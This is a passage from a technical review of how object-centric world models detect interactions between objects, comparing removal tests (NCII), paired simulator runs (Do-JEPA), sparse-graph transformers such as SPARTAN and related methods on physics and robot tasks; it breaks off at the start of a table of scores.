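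On a simple task in which an agent slides an object by bumping into it, the measure separated states with and without influence almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00). For a robot arm that picks up objects, it scored 0.97. A record of actual contacts scored 0.89 and 0.79, respectively, though the contact sensors weren't faulty. For the robot arm, the researchers labeled a state as one of influence if the arm could have reached the object within the time step. This criterion is close to what their measure computes and differs from whether the arm touched the object.

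None of this shows whether one ball affects another. One could sample positions for ball A the way Seitzer and colleagues sample actions, but nobody placed A at random in the recordings, so the model would be extrapolating for most of those positions. Its predictions would also reflect any confounder it had learned to use.

### Taking an object away

One can remove A instead of trying many alternative positions for it. Chuck and colleagues (2025) turned their definition of this null counterfactual into an algorithm called Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII).

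The method begins with a dynamics model that takes a mask as an extra input. The mask is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each receiver and a column for each possible sender. If there is a zero in B's row and A's column, the network predicts B as if A were absent. The network outputs a normal distribution over each object's next state.

Removal tests are most open to criticism because the network has to learn what an object's absence means. The transformer whose error in Pong rose by 1,140 percent after a deletion was never trained on a game with an object missing. Chuck and colleagues describe the same problem in their own method. If the model wasn't trained on data with absent objects, it may assign a low probability to what actually happened, and the test then detects an interaction that doesn't exist. Their best remedy is to collect data in which objects really are absent, so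 in their artificial environments each 50-step recording contains a random selection of the objects.

The robot simulations had no such recordings, so Chuck and colleagues simulated the absence of objects. They trained a second, "passive" model that predicts each object's next state from its own state alone. If this model predicted ball B's next state well, the other balls probably made no difference to B at that step, so the researchers hid some of them at random and kept B's actual next state as the correct answer. The main network learned from many such steps how B moves when it is alone.

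Interactions also have to be frequent enough in the training data for the network to learn them. In many of the environments, they made up between 0.01 and 0.5 percent of the steps, so a network could reach a low error without learning to predict them. Chuck and colleagues therefore oversampled the steps that the passive model predicted badly, so that these made up about a fifth of the network's training samples.

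Simulated absence probably fails for a block that rests on another block. The upper block stays where it is, so a passive model predicts its position perfectly. The procedure then classifies the lower block as irrelevant, hides it, and trains the network to predict that the upper block would stay in the air. A removal test on this network would find no interaction between the two blocks. Only recordings in which the lower block is actually missing could correct this.

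Once the network is trained, NCII compares two predictions for the next state that object $j$ actually reached, one with object $i$ present and one with it masked. There is an interaction if

$$\log p(s'_j \mid s) - \log p(s'_j \mid s \circ s_i) > \epsilon_{\mathrm{null}} ,$$

where $s \circ s_i$ is the present state without $i$. (The equation printed in the paper takes the logarithm of the difference between the two probabilities. The text describes a comparison of log-likelihoods, which requires the difference of the logarithms.)

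Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B's observed speed afterwards is 1.95. The model predicts 2.0 with A and 0.0 without it, both with a spread of 0.1. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the log-likelihoods differ by

$$\frac{(1.95 - 0.0)^2 - (1.95 - 2.0)^2}{2 \times 0.1^2} = 190 .$$

Chuck and colleagues use a threshold of 1, so this counts as an interaction by a wide margin. Suppose instead that B was already rolling and A is somewhere else on the table. Without A, the model predicts 2.02 instead of 2.0, a small discrepancy of the kind any trained network produces. The difference is then $(0.07^2 - 0.05^2)/0.02 = 0.12$, so this doesn't count as an interaction.

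The printed version gives 1.26 for the collision, barely above the threshold. If the spread were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would give 0.66 and miss the collision, while the difference of the logarithms would still be 47.5. The printed version is also undefined whenever removing an object makes the actual outcome more likely.

A threshold of 1 means the outcome has to be at least 2.7 times as probable with the object as without it. This is easier to interpret than a threshold on a derivative, and Chuck and colleagues found that one fixed value worked for all their experiments. But the test still depends on the model's confidence. If the model in the second case were overconfident and gave a spread of 0.01, the same discrepancy of 0.02 would produce a difference of 12 and a false interaction. Chuck and colleagues make this less likely by setting a lower limit on the variance. When a threshold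 of 1 doesn't work, they suggest sorting all the differences into two clusters and putting the threshold between them.

The last part of NCII is another network, the interaction model, which learns to predict the results of the removal test from the current state and action. Testing 16 balls against each other takes 240 comparisons, while this network predicts all the results at once. Chuck and colleagues also expect it to generalize better than a test that relies on a possibly inaccurate dynamics model. They then alternate between the two models. The interaction model's predictions determine which objects to mask, the dynamics model trains with those masks, and the updated dynamics model produces new test results.

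Alternating trains the dynamics model mostly on scenes with irrelevant objects hidden, so a scene with an object removed is closer to its training data. It could also entrench mistakes. If the interaction model wrongly classifies A as irrelevant in a certain kind of collision, the dynamics model has to learn to predict those collisions without A. The better it does this, by using another ball or B's own state, the more the next removal test will seem to confirm that A doesn't matter.

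NCII had lower error rates than attention in every environment that Chuck and colleagues tested. Their main versions of it don't use a transformer. They also tried a version that does, hiding objects by setting attention weights to zero, and it made more errors than the others. They point out that information still gets through when the transformer has several layers. If B can't attend to A, C can still attend to A in the first layer, and B can attend to C in the second. A removal test on a transformer world model should therefore delete A's token from the input. This blocks the indirect path but also raises the softmax weights on the remaining tokens, so the model should be trained on inputs with missing objects.

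### Collisions that removal creates

Removing a ball can undo its effects and also allow a collision that did not happen when the ball was present. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rovai, 2026) shows how much this matters over a whole video.

Rovai's program answers questions about CLEVRER, a collection of videos of colliding objects, using the written record of each scene instead of the images. To find the causes of a collision, it looks up all earlier events involving either of the two objects, then all earlier events involving the objects in those, and so on. If A hits B and B later hits C, A is part of the history of the second collision. The program then treats an event as prevented if any object in its history is removed.

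Rovai proves informally that this rule is correct under three conditions: the record contains every relevant event, events whose history doesn't include the removed object don't depend on it, and removing the object causes no new interactions. The rule also treats every collision in the history as necessary, though a light graze early in the video may not be.

The program correctly answered 99.86 percent of questions about which events were responsible for a collision, but only 48.01 percent of questions about what would happen without a certain object. It used the same record of events for both, so the difficulty lies in predicting the effect of removing an object. Rovai then added a simple guess that if A and B both collided with the removed object, they would collide with each other in its absence. This raised the score to 59.85 percent. A neural network that applies attention to learned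 object vectors reached 75.6 percent on the same questions.

Rovai also tried simulating the scene without the object in a physics engine, which should detect new collisions of any kind, but the score fell to 19.6 percent. Rovai suggests that the simulator's settings would need to match those used to make the videos. The removal test depends on how accurately the model predicts what would happen without the object, and here a crude rule of thumb scored much higher than a physics engine with the wrong parameters.

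NCII is less exposed to this problem because it tests one short time step at a time, so a new collision matters only if it happens within that step. This can still occur. Suppose A sits directly between B and C and stops B just before B would reach C. Without A, B hits C at once and C's predicted state changes, so the test detects an interaction between A and C although they never touch. This result is correct under the null counterfactual, since A did keep B from hitting C, but it counts as an error when the test is scored against a simulator's record of contacts.

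### Sets of causes

Any test that removes one object at a time misses the effect of the two robots that press the same button at the same moment, because the lamp still comes on when only one of them is removed. The obvious response is to remove objects in groups, but for a single receiver on a table with 15 other balls, there are 105 pairs to test and 32,767 groups in total.

Running the test in the other direction as well takes less computation. If we hide everything except the button, the lamp and one robot, the lamp still comes on, so that robot is sufficient. The same test finds the second robot. However, it misses causes that only work together. If a lock opens only when two people turn their keys at the same time, adding one person at a time finds neither of them, while removing one at a time finds both. Running both tests takes only twice as many predictions as running one, and a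 masked dynamics model like NCII's could do it without any change. But it would need training data with nearly everything absent, which are even less common than data with one object missing.

Chuck and colleagues (2024) search for the whole set of causes at once with an algorithm called JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference). JACI uses the definition of functional actual causes, which divides all possible states into regions and labels each region with the objects that matter in it. It learns this division from recorded data, along with a function that assigns each state to a region. The candidate causes in a new state are the objects in its region's label.

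A conventional search for actual causes would have to check, for every state, that no smaller set of objects passes the test. Chuck and colleagues prove that no smaller set can pass if the division as a whole uses the fewest possible labels.

JACI compares states in which an object is in different places, and the recordings contain many of these. It never needs a state without the object, so it suits things that can't sensibly be absent, such as the table. It can also attribute an effect to two objects jointly. However, the search is much harder. Each object can be in the label or out of it, so 16 objects allow 65,536 labels, and the right label for one state depends on how the algorithm divides all the others. In their later paper, Chuck and colleagues (2025) call finding the globally smallest set intractable, and they present the null test as a replacement that needs only one comparison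 per object.

Because JACI learns from observation, it is no better protected against confounders than a derivative is. On the leaning table, B alone would not correctly predict B's path in any region where C is free to vary, so the label would include C.

### Two runs from one saved state

A simulator allows researchers to change the world itself instead of a network's idea of it. In September 2026, Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, used this to train world models. They save the complete state of the simulator and let two versions of the future unfold from it. In one, the agent takes an action $a$. In the other, it takes a reference action $a_\varnothing$, which usually means doing nothing. For each object, they take the difference between the two futures,

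$$\Delta z_{t+\ell} = z^{a}_{t+\ell} - z^{a_\varnothing}_{t+\ell} ,$$

where $z$ is the object's slot and $\ell$ counts the time steps since the action. Both runs share the same starting state and the same random noise, so the difference is the effect of the action in this one case. It is a counterfactual in the strict sense, with every unrecorded influence held fixed.

The copy of the simulator's state has to be complete. An early version for one of Resani and Shi's environments restored the positions of the bodies but not the simulator's internal record of contacts, and runs that should have been identical differed by 1.6 units. After they corrected this, the difference was exactly zero.

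Each pair of runs provides two kinds of labels, so the model does not need to be given the true graph. The first kind marks the objects the action affects directly, which are those that differ between the runs after the first step. The second kind marks arrows between objects and depends on when the other objects respond. An object's onset is the first step at which its difference between the runs exceeds a threshold. If object $j$ starts to respond one step after object $i$, the pair gets a label for an arrow from $i$ to $j$.

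The model has a matching part for each kind of label. A mask distributes the action over the slots, with weights that sum to one. Gates between 0 and 1 control how much of the effect each slot can pass to every other slot. The gates multiply the attention weights, and because the products don't have to sum to one, a closed gate blocks the connection.

Resani and Shi tested this in an artificial system with a known graph. Four objects form a ring, and each passes some of its motion to the next. The action is a push at a point near one of the objects, so the model has to infer which object the push hits. Three more slots contain nuisance variables, which the action can't affect. During training, a hidden common cause made these variables correlate strongly with the action. Resani and Shi reversed the correlation in the test.

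Sparsity alone didn't lead the model to the right slot, although it is often assumed to. The mask connected the action to a single slot, but this was a nuisance slot in every test case. Training the model to predict the difference between the two runs didn't help either. The action could still enter through any slot, and later connections could carry its effect to the right place. With labels for the direct target, the mask selected the correct slot in 99.95 percent of cases. But Resani and Shi also made the mask more decisive by lowering a setting at the same time, and they didn't run a comparison with that setting held fixed, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

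The gates followed a similar pattern. Without onset labels they were open almost everywhere, and adding the labels raised their AUROC from 0.624 to 0.975. This score compares the gates with onset labels from the test runs, so by itself it mainly shows that the model learned what it was taught. The average gates provide a more independent check. When cut off at 0.5, they recovered exactly the four arrows of the ring in all three training runs. The gates averaged 0.95 on those arrows and no more than 0.005 elsewhere.

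Prediction error did not reflect any of this. The model with the lowest error had no mask, so it did not indicate where the action enters.

Resani and Shi present their method as an alternative to Causal-JEPA, which hides objects from the model during training but leaves the recorded events unchanged. They compared it with their own version of Causal-JEPA's training, using the same slots from images of the block-pushing task Push-T. Their method lowered the error in the block's predicted position from 39.0 to 27.2 pixels. It also distinguished actions that would move the block from actions that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.69, while hiding objects did no better than chance. But most of the improvement seems to come from the additional data. A control model that trained on the same pairs of runs as ordinary examples, without comparing the runs in each pair, had an even lower position error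 of 24.9 pixels and an AUROC of 0.67.

Comparing the runs helped more in other experiments. In a simulated task in which a robot finger pushes a block, it reduced the error in predicted effects by about 20 percent when the block's mass and friction changed, relative to a control with the same data. But it also raised the error in predicting what actually happens by more than 50 percent. This increase disappeared when Resani and Shi first trained the model normally and added the comparison afterwards, but the error in predicted effects then fell by only about 13 percent.

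A model that is better at identifying which objects will respond may not be better at predicting how they will move. In the physics puzzles of PHYRE, a model with labels for the responding objects located them much better than a control did (AUROC 0.81 versus 0.58), but its predictions of their motion were worse.

### The time between observations

Onset labels depend on recording events in the right order. Suppose A strikes B, and B strikes C 30 milliseconds later. If the recording has a frame every 30 milliseconds, B responds one frame before C, and the labels contain an arrow from A to B and one from B to C. If it has a frame every 100 milliseconds, B and C may respond in the same frame. A chain from A through B to C then produces the same onsets as a fork, in which A strikes both B and C, so no method can tell the two apart from onsets alone.

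Resani and Shi measured this with six objects on a ring. An effect passed through four stages, and they varied how many stages fell between two observations. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Stages per observation | Labels compared with direct arrows | Gates compared with direct arrows | Gates compared with all effects within the interval | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
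| 1 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.0103 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.502 | 0.992 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.337 | 0.894 | 0.0104 |

As the observations become sparser, the direct arrows disappear from the labels and then from the gates. The model instead learns, rather well, which objects an effect can reach before the next observation. The prediction error stays the same throughout, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that the meaning of the graph had changed.

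Derivatives and removal tests have the same limit, because they also report an effect of A on C if it can pass through B between two recorded states. A graph that includes these indirect effects may be more useful for a robot that only needs to predict what its next move could disturb, but it is the wrong graph for working out which ball hit which.

Observing more often doesn't necessarily solve the problem for onset labels, because they require a delay of exactly one step. With a frame every 10 milliseconds, B in the example would respond three frames before C, and the rule would find no arrow between them. In the artificial ring, every effect takes one step to reach the next object, but billiard balls roll for very different lengths of time between collisions, so no single frame rate would suit a whole shot. Two unrelated objects can also happen to respond one step apart, so Resani and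 Shi call the earlier object only a candidate cause.

The labels also miss interactions that the agent's action doesn't cause. If A and B collide in the same way in both runs, the difference between the runs is zero for both objects, so the collision isn't labeled.

Outside a simulator, nobody can restore the starting state exactly or repeat the noise. A robot can push the same block twice from nearly the same position, but the difference between the two results then includes the noise of both trials. If each result has a standard deviation of 1 centimeter and the true effect is half a centimeter, it takes about 32 pairs of trials to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. The result is an average over many similar pushes, which doesn't show what would have happened in one particular push. A real robot can still take random actions like those Seitzer and colleagues use,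 and their measure needs only averages. Even such experiments are impossible with recorded traffic, because nobody can send the same drivers through the same intersection again without the cyclist.

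## Models that infer an interaction graph as they predict

Researchers can still use recorded traffic to train a model that must infer which objects affect which before it makes predictions. It represents these effects as a graph with directed edges between the objects. If there is no edge from object A to object B, no information about A can reach the prediction for B. Each edge also adds a penalty to the training loss, so training favors keeping an edge only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that penalty.

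Under the first rule, if the graph has no edge from A to B, moving A can't change the prediction for B. The network's arithmetic guarantees this, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that a small weight means a small effect (premise 2 of the argument for attention maps). The second rule makes premise 3 more plausible, since relying on an unnecessary object raises the loss. A graph of this kind limits what the model can predict during training, so it isn't a post hoc reading.

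Neither rule supports premise 4, that whatever helps to predict an outcome is one of its causes. On the leaning table, C's path helps to predict B's, so the model keeps the edge from C to B because the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty for including it. A present edge also guarantees less than a missing one, because the network may receive A's content and ignore it.

### Why a tiny weight on the true cause is enough

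Lei and colleagues developed SPARTAN because they doubted that ordinary attention would reliably identify the objects that matter. They consider a system with one true edge and many irrelevant objects. An ordinary transformer can predict such a system well as long as its attention weight on the true cause isn't zero, and training doesn't require that weight to be the largest.

Suppose B's next state depends only on A, but the weights in B's update are 0.01 on A and 0.99 on C. If C's value vector is the same wherever C is, C contributes only a constant. The feed-forward network can subtract it and multiply the rest by 100, which recovers A's content exactly. The prediction is perfect, but applying a threshold of 0.05 to the weights would remove the only true arrow, from A to B, and add a false one from C to B.

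If each edge in the same system is either open or closed, and each open edge adds a penalty to the loss, the graph with an edge only from A clearly has the lowest loss. A graph with edges from both A and C incurs a penalty for an unnecessary edge, and a graph with an edge only from C predicts badly.

### How SPARTAN draws an edge

SPARTAN is a transformer that draws a new graph in every layer for every state. The query of receiver $i$ and the key of sender $j$ determine the probability of an edge:

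$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bern}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin flip that gives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If B's query has a dot product of 4 with A's key and −4 with C's, the two edges have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The network computes the probabilities separately, so they don't have to sum to one. A ball that rolls alone can therefore have zero incoming edges, which a softmax doesn't allow.

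The results of the coin flips then mask ordinary attention:

$$h_i = \frac{\sum_j A_{ij} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})\, v_j}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})} .$$

If $A_{ij}$ is 0, object $j$ contributes nothing to the sum. The network adds $h_i$ to object $i$'s state, and a feed-forward network turns the result into the prediction. Because the queries and keys depend on the current state, an edge from A to B can appear as A approaches and disappear after the collision.

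The formula in the paper has no mask in the denominator. Taken literally, it would let a masked ball affect the prediction, because moving that ball would rescale the content of all the others. To block the ball completely, the network has to leave it out of both sums. The earlier explanation of why SPARTAN tolerates deletions better than an ordinary transformer assumes that the network does this.

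Coin flips make training difficult because a slightly higher score usually leaves the result unchanged and so provides no gradient. Lei and colleagues use a standard remedy, the Gumbel softmax trick, which adds random noise to the scores and replaces the jump between 0 and 1 with a steep slope, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities.

### Counting paths through the layers

SPARTAN accounts for detours, such as a route from A to C by way of B, by multiplying the graphs of its $L$ layers:

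$$\bar A = (A^{L} + I) \cdots (A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I) .$$

As in attention rollout, the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connections. The entry $\bar A_{ij}$ is the number of paths from $j$ to $i$, and $j$ is a parent of $i$ in the local causal graph if this entry is at least 1.

Suppose the first layer has one edge, from A to B, and the second has one edge, from B to C. With rows for receivers and columns for senders, both in the order A, B, C,

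$$\bar A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The 1 in the bottom left corner represents the path from A through B to C. If the two edges swap layers, B passes its content to C before it receives anything from A, and that entry becomes 0.

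Training penalizes the sum of all entries, which is 6 for the first arrangement and 5 for the second. If A does not affect C within the time step, the penalty therefore favors the arrangement without the false path. If both layers had both edges, the sum would be 8, so the penalty also discourages needless repetition.

In CoDA and attention rollout, map entries are never zero, so small weights can build up over many layers, whereas a zero in SPARTAN's product means that there is no route.

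### Removing edges without losing accuracy

The simplest way to penalize paths is to add them to the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ with a fixed weight. Lei and colleagues found that the result was sensitive to this weight, and a high value left the model with no connections. They therefore look for the smallest number of paths that keeps the loss at or below a target $\tau$, which they set to the loss of a fully connected model:

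$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[|\bar A|\big] + \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] - \tau\big) .$$

Here $|\bar A|$ is the sum of the entries, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the prediction error. Training raises $\lambda$ while the error is above the target and lowers it when the error is below. Because $\lambda$ starts high, the model first learns to predict, opening more edges as it does so. Once the error is low enough, the number of edges gradually falls.

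The penalty uses the number of paths averaged over the data, so an edge adds to it only in the states in which the edge is open. On a table with 16 balls, a fixed graph that allows for every collision has 240 edges open in every state. An edge that opens in 1 percent of the recorded steps adds 0.01 to the average. It also helps only in those steps, so the penalty isn't biased against rare collisions.

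SPARTAN thus defines an interaction implicitly. An edge that adds one path is worth keeping in a given kind of state when it lowers the expected error there by more than $1/\lambda$. A very light touch may fall below this threshold, as it can in a removal test. Training sets $\lambda$ automatically, but people still chose the target and the units of error.

The missing edges did not make SPARTAN's predictions worse. Its error was 8.60 in Pong, compared with 8.83 for an ordinary transformer, and 246.6 in the physics simulator CREATE, compared with 265.5. Its graphs were also much closer to the true ones.

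Lei and colleagues titled the first version of their paper, from 2024, *A Sparse Transformer Learning Local Causation*, but published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters*. They also made the language of the abstract more cautious, replacing "sparse local causal models" with "sparse, context-dependent interaction graphs". They kept nearly the same central claim, that the model can learn "local causal graphs" that accurately reflect the interactions between objects.

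### Choosing from a list of graphs

SPARTAN decides on each edge separately. A 2024 method by Hwang and colleagues instead learns a codebook, a limited list of graphs, and selects one for each state. Lei and colleagues describe this method as the most similar to their own model, SPARTAN, since it also uses a sparsity penalty. However, it needs the objects' states as input, whereas SPARTAN can work with vectors from an image encoder.

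A codebook gives each local graph a clear region, made up of all the states for which the model selects the same entry. Training determines these regions, so nobody has to choose them.

The disadvantage of a codebook is that it needs a separate entry for each interaction graph. If at most one pair of 16 balls can collide in a time step, the codebook needs 120 entries for the possible pairs and one for no collision. Allowing two separate collisions in the same step adds another 5,460. SPARTAN can combine edges freely, so it doesn't need to store these graphs.

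### Letting controllers pick the pairs

Orujlu and colleagues treat each edge as an agent's decision and train the agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards each choice according to its consequences. Their Causal Process Models have two such agents, called controllers. The first picks pairs of interacting objects and links each pair to one of the "force" nodes mentioned earlier. The second decides whether the force changes one or both objects.

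This separates taking part in an interaction from being affected by it. When two equal balls collide, both contribute to the force and both change direction. When a heavy block pushes a light one in the test environment, both contribute but only the light block may be affected. A force can act only on objects that helped produce it.

The controllers also redraw the graph after an intervention. Orujlu and colleagues consider what happens if somebody picks up a ball just before it hits another. A graph for the original time step would still have the arrows for the collision, even though the balls no longer collide. No local graph can therefore answer a counterfactual question unless the model works out which edges the changed scene would have.

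The rewards come from two further networks, which are meant to favor choices of edges that lead to accurate predictions. These networks must also be learned, so training alternates between three stages. It first improves the predictions while the controllers stay fixed, then the reward networks, and then the controllers.

Orujlu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated environment where heavier objects push lighter ones. They trained it to predict one step ahead, then had it predict up to ten. It broadly outperformed ten other models, including an ordinary transformer, and its advantage grew with the number of steps. But they did not compare it with a mask like SPARTAN's, so it isn't clear whether reinforcement learning is a better way to choose edges. The test also included only pushes between two objects, which matches the model's built-in limit of two objects per force.

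### Edges that depend on the action

A robot needs to know which interactions its next action would create. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes an arm that pushes a red block into a blue one. The graph for this push has an edge from the gripper to the red block and another from the red block to the blue block. If the arm had grasped the red block instead, an edge for a different contact would replace the first edge, and the second might disappear. Yang, Sun and Zhao object that earlier models with local graphs, including SPARTAN, don't necessarily infer a new graph for a different action in the same physical circumstances.

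Their model first infers the circumstances, such as mass, friction and random disturbances, from what actually happened. It then keeps them fixed, replaces the action and computes a new graph $G$ together with a table of edge strengths $W$:

$$W = G \odot \Omega .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the model multiplies the tables entry by entry. $G$ comes from gates that can close completely, and $\Omega$ contains a positive or negative strength for every pair. An attention weight combines the likelihood and strength of an interaction in one positive number, so a weight of 0.05 could mean that the interaction is unlikely or certain but weak. Separate tables can distinguish these cases, and a negative strength can represent an effect in the opposite direction.

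The model rules out edges between some pairs of objects in advance, using a template for object types, such as grippers and supports, and a check of whether the geometry makes an interaction possible. These restrictions make the graph easier to learn, but the model can't infer an excluded edge, whatever the data contain.

*WhatIf* also proves that recorded actions are enough to predict the effect of deliberately choosing an action, provided that the recordings include that action and nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. The proof concerns the effects of the robot's actions, so it doesn't guarantee that an edge between two blocks is correct.

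Even then, recordings show only how often each action succeeds. Suppose two pushes each separate the blocks in half of all trials. They might succeed in the same trials, so that switching pushes would never change the outcome, or in opposite trials, so that switching would always change it. Each recorded trial contains only one push, so the data fit both possibilities. Drawing a separate graph for each push doesn't resolve this without further assumptions about the physical circumstances.

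### Explicit graphs that are not causal

A model can have an explicit graph whose edges have little to do with causes. *World-as-Graph* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects each slot to the $K$ slots whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. This rule has no learned parameters.

Suppose a slot has three entries, for redness, blueness and position. A red ball has the slot (1, 0, 0.2), a second red ball on the other side of the table has (1, 0, −0.2), and a blue ball that touches the first red ball has (0, 1, 0.2). The cosine similarity is 0.92 between the two red balls and 0.04 between the two balls that touch. With $K = 1$, the graph would connect the first red ball to the other red ball. Real slots have many more entries, and similarity may sometimes reflect closeness, but nothing ensures that it reflects influence. Each slot also gets exactly $K$ neighbors, even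 when nothing on the table interacts.

The graph still determines what the model learns. A network passes information along the graph's edges, and during training the model hides either the objects that appear most often among other objects' neighbors or those whose neighbors change most, then has to reconstruct their states. This training resembles Causal-JEPA's, except that Causal-JEPA hides objects at random and has no explicit graph.

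Two reinforcement learning models use the word "causal" for scores that belong to single objects. In STICA, the model from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, each object $k$ has a score $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the agent's decision. The networks that choose actions and estimate their value multiply their attention weights by a factor based on these scores. COMET, the model from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, uses the same mechanism. For the attention between objects $i$ and $j$, its formula gives

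$$\alpha_i \alpha_j + (1 - \alpha_i)(1 - \alpha_j) .$$

The factor is 0.82 if both scores are 0.9 or both are 0.1, and 0.18 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1. It therefore separates relevant objects from irrelevant ones, but it can't show which two relevant objects are about to collide, because every pair with the same scores gets the same factor.

COMET's training loss doesn't penalize high scores either, so a high score needn't mean that the object was necessary. The COMET paper describes its scores as relevance weights. The STICA paper likewise states that it uses "causality" to mean dependencies between tokens, not in the sense of causal inference.

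### Few edges may still be the wrong ones

A sparsity penalty limits the number of edges but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. It can't distinguish between the two robot arms that always move together. Resani and Shi's sparse mask selected a nuisance slot every time.

Better training data can help with problems that a penalty can't fix. Lei and colleagues trained SPARTAN on recordings from several versions of each simulated environment. In one version of Pong, the left paddle moves away from the ball instead of following it, so a rule that uses the paddle to predict the ball no longer works in every version. They also included the ball's previous position in the image of the ball. This shows which way the ball is moving, so inferring its direction from the paddle does less to improve the model's predictions.

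The assumption that interactions are sparse may be wrong. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, examined common simulated robot tasks and found that global sparsity was rare. The dynamics were sparse only in certain states, with patterns that came in short clusters, for example during contact. This favors a graph that changes with the state over a fixed one. The right number of edges also varies, so a sparsity penalty that suits most of a billiards game may remove true edges during the opening shot, when many balls touch at once.

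No theorem guarantees that SPARTAN finds the right graph. Lei and colleagues note that the causal discovery methods they build on have theoretical guarantees, but the researchers don't prove any for scenes where the set of objects varies. Such theorems usually assume a fixed list of variables. A street with three cars has a different list from a street with thirty, and the model has to use the same parameters for both.

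*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines SPARTAN's mask and path penalty with a theory of when sparsity is useful. The theory requires sparsity in the network that generates the motion from the system's parameters. The combination is promising, but the graph's edges connect a system's parameters to its components, not balls to each other.

### Hard choices and leaking slots

All-or-nothing edges are also difficult to train. If the edge from A to B is closed in a certain kind of collision, the network doesn't receive A's content in those collisions and can't learn to use it. Opening the edge then brings no immediate benefit, so it may stay closed. SPARTAN reduces this risk by learning to predict before it removes many edges, and by drawing edges at random, which occasionally opens an unlikely one.

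Orujlu and colleagues needed more precautions for their controllers. Each edge carries a penalty of 0.1, plus another 0.1 if a controller proposes it but a later check rejects it. The model ignores edges with very weak effects and penalizes controllers for selecting them. A bonus for varied choices keeps the controllers from settling on one graph too early. Orujlu and colleagues did not extensively test how much the results depend on these settings, so it is hard to know how well they would carry over to another environment.

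Encoder errors can also make an explicit graph wrong. If B's slot already contains a trace of A's position, the model can predict a collision without an edge from A. Nothing in an ordinary transformer's training particularly favors this trace over A's own slot. SPARTAN's training does favor it, because the penalty applies to an edge from A but not to information already in B's slot. The more accurately the model can predict from the trace, the more likely the true edge is to disappear.

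Lei and colleagues avoided this in their simulations by encoding every object separately. For future work, they suggest training the encoder together with the world model, hoping that a preference for sparse graphs would separate the objects. But the sparsity penalty alone could have the opposite effect, because the model needs one fewer edge if the encoder puts A's position into B's slot.

### Adaptation, planning and cost

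Models without an explicit graph can also handle interactions well. Causal-JEPA answers many counterfactual questions about collisions, and COMET plans with a transformer that applies ordinary attention to slots. Early in training, COMET had a higher average score across eight visual tasks than the models it was compared with. Accurate prediction alone is therefore not enough reason to use an explicit graph, and the best evidence so far for using one is that it helps a model adapt.

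SPARTAN represents each version of an environment with an extra token, added to the object tokens. The training data label each recording with its version, but not with the objects that behave differently in it. The model has to learn which objects these are by drawing edges to them from the extra token. These edges count towards the penalty, so training favours changing as few objects as possible. If gravity affects only the ball, for example, the token needs an edge to the ball and none to the paddles.

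To adapt a model to an unknown environment, Lei and colleagues searched for the token that best fitted five short recordings. They tested environments from the training data and new ones, such as a version of Pong with gravity on the left side and a changed bounce. In CREATE, the new environments had different numbers of objects. SPARTAN consistently had the lowest error. In familiar environments, it often did as well as it would have if given the environment's identity.

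However, the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's contribution. Lei and colleagues adapted the ordinary transformer by continuing to train its parameters, but adapted SPARTAN by finding just one new token. Some of SPARTAN's advantage may come from this smaller search. Finding a token is also more limited than continued training. If balls began to teleport, there might be no token that describes the change, whereas an ordinary transformer could learn it from enough data.

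Modeling interactions explicitly has also helped agents plan. Orujlu and colleagues had an agent move an object to a target in as few steps as possible, and it broadly did better with their model than with the alternatives. In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Feng (2025) found that a model with separate modules for interactions learned robotic tasks from less data and generalized better than other world models.

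*World-as-Graph* reports improvements of up to 30 percentage points on visual reasoning and robot tasks, although its edges represent similarity. Such gains are therefore not evidence that a model's edges are causal. The model also gives each object its own memory, which may account for part of the improvement.

Whether a sparse graph reduces computation depends on the design. SPARTAN computes a score for every pair of objects before it masks any of them, so a sparse graph doesn't reduce that step. On traffic scenes with about 800 map lines and 50 vehicles, it trained for up to two weeks on four graphics processors, compared with less than one week for the ordinary transformer. *World-as-Graph* passes information only between each slot and its few neighbors. It reports training 2.4 times as fast and using up to 16.4 times less peak graphics memory.

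## Accuracy of attention and its rivals where the true interactions are known

A graph that is easy to compute or useful can still have the wrong edges. Researchers can count those errors in a simulator that records every interaction, and several teams have done so for attention weights and competing methods. The teams used different scores, and the choice of score can determine which method looks better.

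### Five scores for one collision

Suppose six balls, A to F, are on a table and A hits B. Both balls change course, so the true local graph has an arrow from A to B and one from B to A. The other 28 ordered pairs don't interact. A threshold of 0.2 on an attention map keeps the true arrow from A to B and three arrows for pairs that don't interact. It removes the true arrow from B to A, which has a weight of 0.15. The table compares the resulting graph with one that has no arrows.

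| Score | Attention map | No arrows |
|---|---|---|
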